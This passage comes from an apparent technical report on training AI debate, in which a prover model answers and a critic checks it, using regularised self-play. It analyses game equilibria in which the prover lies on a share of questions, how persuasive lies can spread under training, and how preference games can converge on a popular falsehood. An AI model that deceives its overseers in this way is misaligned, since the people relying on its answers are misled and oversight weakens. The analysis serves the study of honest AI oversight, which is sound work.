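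Sokota and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game the policies converge to a single fixed point. If no payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value, the step size $\eta$ must be at most $\alpha$, and each step then divides the bound on the remaining divergence by $1+\eta\alpha$. Halving the bound takes about 70 steps when $\alpha=\eta=0.1$ and about 7,000 when both are 0.01. Convergence is not guaranteed when $\alpha=0$.

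The fixed point differs from the equilibrium of the original game. When the reference policy is uniform, the fixed point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favor better strategies but sometimes use worse ones. Such a policy stays exploitable no matter how long training continues.

### What the pull does to honesty

In the nitpicking game, where the prover is honest on 60% of questions at equilibrium, the fixed point is easy to calculate. If the reference prover is honest with probability $p_0$ and the reference critic hunts with probability $q_0$, then

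$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{q-0.3}{\alpha}, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{0.6-p}{\alpha} .$$

With uniform references and $\alpha=0.1$ for both players, the prover is honest about 66% of the time and the critic hunts about 36% of the time. Honesty rises above 60%, even though the prover's reference pulls it toward 50%, because the critic's reference pulls hunting up from 30% toward 50%, and more hunting makes honesty more advantageous for the prover.

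Replacing the prover's reference with one that is 90% honest raises honesty to about 75%. The critic's reference can matter just as much. A uniform reference for the prover and an 80% hunting reference for the critic would give about 77% honesty.

With small steps, players near the fixed point circle it while approaching at a rate of exactly $\alpha$. The next table uses the 90% honest reference for the prover and a uniform reference for the critic.

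| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Honesty at the fixed point | Share of a small swing left after one lap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.03 | 63% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 75% |
| 0.001 | 60% | 97% |

A penalty strong enough to stop the cycling within about one full cycle also moves honesty a long way toward the reference. Keeping the change in honesty small requires a weaker penalty, which takes many cycles to damp the swings.

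Developers who train language models from human feedback commonly subtract a KL penalty of this form, with the starting model as the reference. They may do this to keep the text fluent, but in an oversight game the penalty would also damp cycles and pull the honesty rate toward that of the starting model. This is useful when the starting model is more honest than the game's equilibrium, as in the table, but the honesty then comes from earlier training, while the game's payoffs push the model toward less honesty.

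In a game that rewards honesty, the same pull does harm by keeping the prover from becoming fully honest. When nitpicked truths win 85% of the time in the nitpicking game, then without the penalty, honesty goes to 100%. With $\alpha=0.1$ and uniform references, about 3.5% of answers remain lies. If the starting prover were honest only 10% of the time, about 12% of answers would be lies.

The penalty also affects tests for cycling. At the 75% fixed point, neither player's policy is changing, yet a fresh critic trained without the penalty could win about 3 percentage points more often than the current one, and a fresh prover about 8. Gains that stay the same from checkpoint to checkpoint may therefore come from the penalty rather than a cycle.

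### Moving the reference

To reach the original equilibrium, a developer can let the players settle, make the policies they settled on the new references, and repeat. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, worked out the theory. They put the penalty into the reward. If the player uses policy $\pi$ with reference $\rho$ and chooses action $a$, and the opponent uses $\pi'$ with reference $\rho'$ and chooses $b$, the player's reward becomes

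$$r(a,b) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} + \alpha\log\frac{\pi'(b)}{\rho'(b)} .$$

Each player pays for its own departure from its reference and collects what the opponent pays, so the game is still zero-sum. Perolat and colleagues prove that with the changed reward, learning converges to a fixed point instead of recurring. If $\pi_k$ is the fixed point of round $k$ and $\pi^*$ the original equilibrium, then, adding up both players' divergences,

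$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_k) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{k-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1}) .$$

Every round that changes the policies therefore brings them closer to equilibrium.

In the nitpicking game, with $\alpha=0.1$ and an initial reference that is 90% honest, honesty after successive rounds is about 75%, 58%, 56%, 59% and 60%. Between the second and third rounds, honesty moves away from its equilibrium of 60%, but the critic moves further toward its own, so the total divergence still falls. The method removes the bias of the reference and the extra honesty it produced. Developers whose game has a dishonest equilibrium therefore have a reason not to use the method.

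*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which used this method with neural networks. Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, so bluffing matters. The paper first illustrates the method on matching pennies, with references that show heads 99.9% of the time. The first round settles with one player at 89.6% heads and the other at 26.3%, and later rounds bring both toward one half. In the full game, DeepNash trained for a fixed number of steps in each round and moved gradually from one reference to the next. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the largest online Stratego platform, which put it in third place.

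DeepNash's impressive play doesn't show how close it came to equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues consider it intractable to train a best response to measure exploitability during training. They also had to remove moves with very low probability from the policy, because a network of this kind gives every legal move some probability and so occasionally makes a terrible one. It's hard to see how a developer would do the same with a prover's rare lies, since a lie can take many wordings and may consist entirely of likely words.

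In magnetic mirror descent, moving the reference has less theory behind it. Sokota and colleagues tried it in small games, and also tried lowering $\alpha$ gradually. Both versions approached equilibrium about as well as, or better than, counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker-like games. But according to *NashDreamer* (2026), neither version has a known convergence proof yet.

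### How far ordinary methods get

These results suggest that some apparent failures of self-play come from too little regularisation. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in about 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information. They included liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have millions of distinct situations but are small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly.

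One study compared magnetic mirror descent, PPO and another general-purpose policy-gradient method with specialised methods: DeepNash's method and others based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation. It tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method in each game, then ran the best five settings ten more times each. None of the specialised methods outperformed the first group. DeepNash's method and neural fictitious self-play sometimes matched it, while PSRO mostly did badly.

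PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions, so it works much like a pull toward a uniform reference. The best average results came with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to values from 0 to 0.01. This may explain why Sokota and colleagues, who ran PPO with default settings, found that it didn't reliably become less exploitable with training.

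Rudolph and colleagues don't claim their results are conclusive. Four of their five games are rather alike, they tested only the original version of some specialised methods, and they stopped all runs after 10 million steps, though preliminary tests suggested that further training would still help. Their finding also doesn't transfer directly to language models. Choosing words uniformly at random produces gibberish, so a strong pull toward the uniform distribution would ruin the answers. The reference has to be a competent language model instead, and its honesty then matters because training pulls the policy toward it.

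*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that an ordinary policy-gradient method, trained in self-play, comes close to a regularised equilibrium at some point in training. The guarantee is for the best iterate, so a developer would still have to find out which checkpoint that was.

### When the pull weakens

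Lowering $\alpha$ during training to let the model keep improving can bring the cycle back if the step size stays the same. In the nitpicking game with a 90% honest reference for the prover and updates of size $\eta=1$, the players spiral outward again once $\alpha$ drops below about 0.02. Training would look settled for a long time and then start to oscillate, even though the judge and the questions had not changed.

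A constant penalty can also fail to keep the prover honest, because it applies to whole answers rather than to honesty itself. Suppose the starting model lies on 10% of questions, and one in a hundred of its lies is so persuasive that it wins 50 percentage points more often than any other answer. These lies start as 0.1% of answers. Against a fixed opponent, the penalised optimum multiplies their weight relative to other answers by $e^{0.5/\alpha}$, so they end up as about 13% of answers at $\alpha=0.1$ and about 96% at $\alpha=0.05$. Early in training the prover may have rarely produced one, so the honesty rate can stay near that of the starting model for a while, then fall as further training gives the prover more chances to find them. Whether these lies last depends on whether the critic learns to expose them.

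### Preference games between language models

Most last-iterate results for language models concern preference games, which are simpler than debate. In a preference game, two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a person drawn from some population prefers its answer. The game is symmetric, so a single network can play both sides. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

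Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, describe work, much of it from 2025, that applies last-iterate methods to this game. They build on one of these methods, COMAL, whose guarantee has the same form as the inequality for DeepNash's moving reference. Every update brings the policy closer to equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new policy and the old one.

Cai and Zheng extend the result to a game in which one side gives $k$ answers, the other gives $\ell$, and the person picks a favorite from all of them. The game is not symmetric when $k$ and $\ell$ differ, but they show that the two sides' gradients are exact opposites whenever both use the same policy, so one network is still enough. Under their assumptions about how people choose, COMAL's last iterate also converges to an equilibrium in this game.

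The guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes. It also requires the starting policy to give positive probability to the same answers as the equilibrium does. Cai and Zheng know of no general guarantee that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in games with more than two players. Their result for these games requires storing past policies and drawing one at random. They leave experiments with language models to future work.

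Even a perfect guarantee of last-iterate convergence would be little evidence that a model is honest. Cai and Zheng point out that if a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time. If the majority prefers a falsehood, the last iterate converges to a model that always repeats it, and preference games have no critic whose job is to change people's minds.

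*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses self-play fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a set of good answers by telling them apart from answers its previous version wrote. The paper treats this as a zero-sum game between the model and a second player, which assigns rewards to separate the two kinds of answer. The game resembles a GAN, except that the reward player is built from the model and its earlier version. After $K$ rounds, the duality gap of the time-averaged players is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{K}$.

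Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the average, whereas people use the last model. The theorem also assumes that the networks can represent the ideal policy and the true reward exactly. Their main experiments ran for three rounds on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and scores mostly rose. On one science benchmark, the smallest model went from 55.1% to 56.7% and then 57.1%. Gradients stayed at a steady size in their version of the method, while in an older version the gradients started near 10,000 and fell almost to zero. These are signs of stable optimisation, but three rounds are too few to reveal a cycle.

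### Where debate training departs from the theory

Most of these theorems assume that players know their gradients exactly, but in debate training a player estimates them from a sample of debates with noisy verdicts. The estimation error hurts lookahead methods more than it hurts a penalty. Suppose every gradient in the game $xy$ has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$. With extragradient steps, the inward movement per step and the variance added by the noise are both proportional to $\eta^2$, so the players keep wandering, typically about $1.4s$ from equilibrium, however small the steps are. If they instead take ordinary steps with a penalty that pulls them toward zero with strength 0.1, the typical distance is about $0.3s$ at $\eta=0.01$ and $0.1s$ at $\eta=0.001$. Lookahead would need larger batches to get equally close, in addition to the extra computation for its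 trial steps.

The theorems for magnetic mirror descent and DeepNash's method also treat policies as tables, in which the probability of each action in each situation can change separately. A language model uses the same weights for all questions and both roles, so an update that reduces cycling on mathematics questions might increase it on medical ones. When policies aren't tables, there isn't even a general guarantee that training has reached an equilibrium if it settles. Extragradient methods also get trapped in the attractors that Hsieh and colleagues constructed.

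Debate between a prover and a critic with a frozen judge has two players and fixed rules, which is where the theory is strongest. Perolat and colleagues' convergence proof also covers networks of players whose pairwise games are zero-sum, but it doesn't cover a judge that learns from correct answers, because that judge shares some goals with each player and its learning changes the other players' rewards. The judge's learning also moves the equilibrium. In the nitpicking game, a judge that gradually stops falling for nitpicks raises the equilibrium honesty rate from 60% to 100%. The prover's last policy could then follow the equilibrium closely and still not settle until the judge did.
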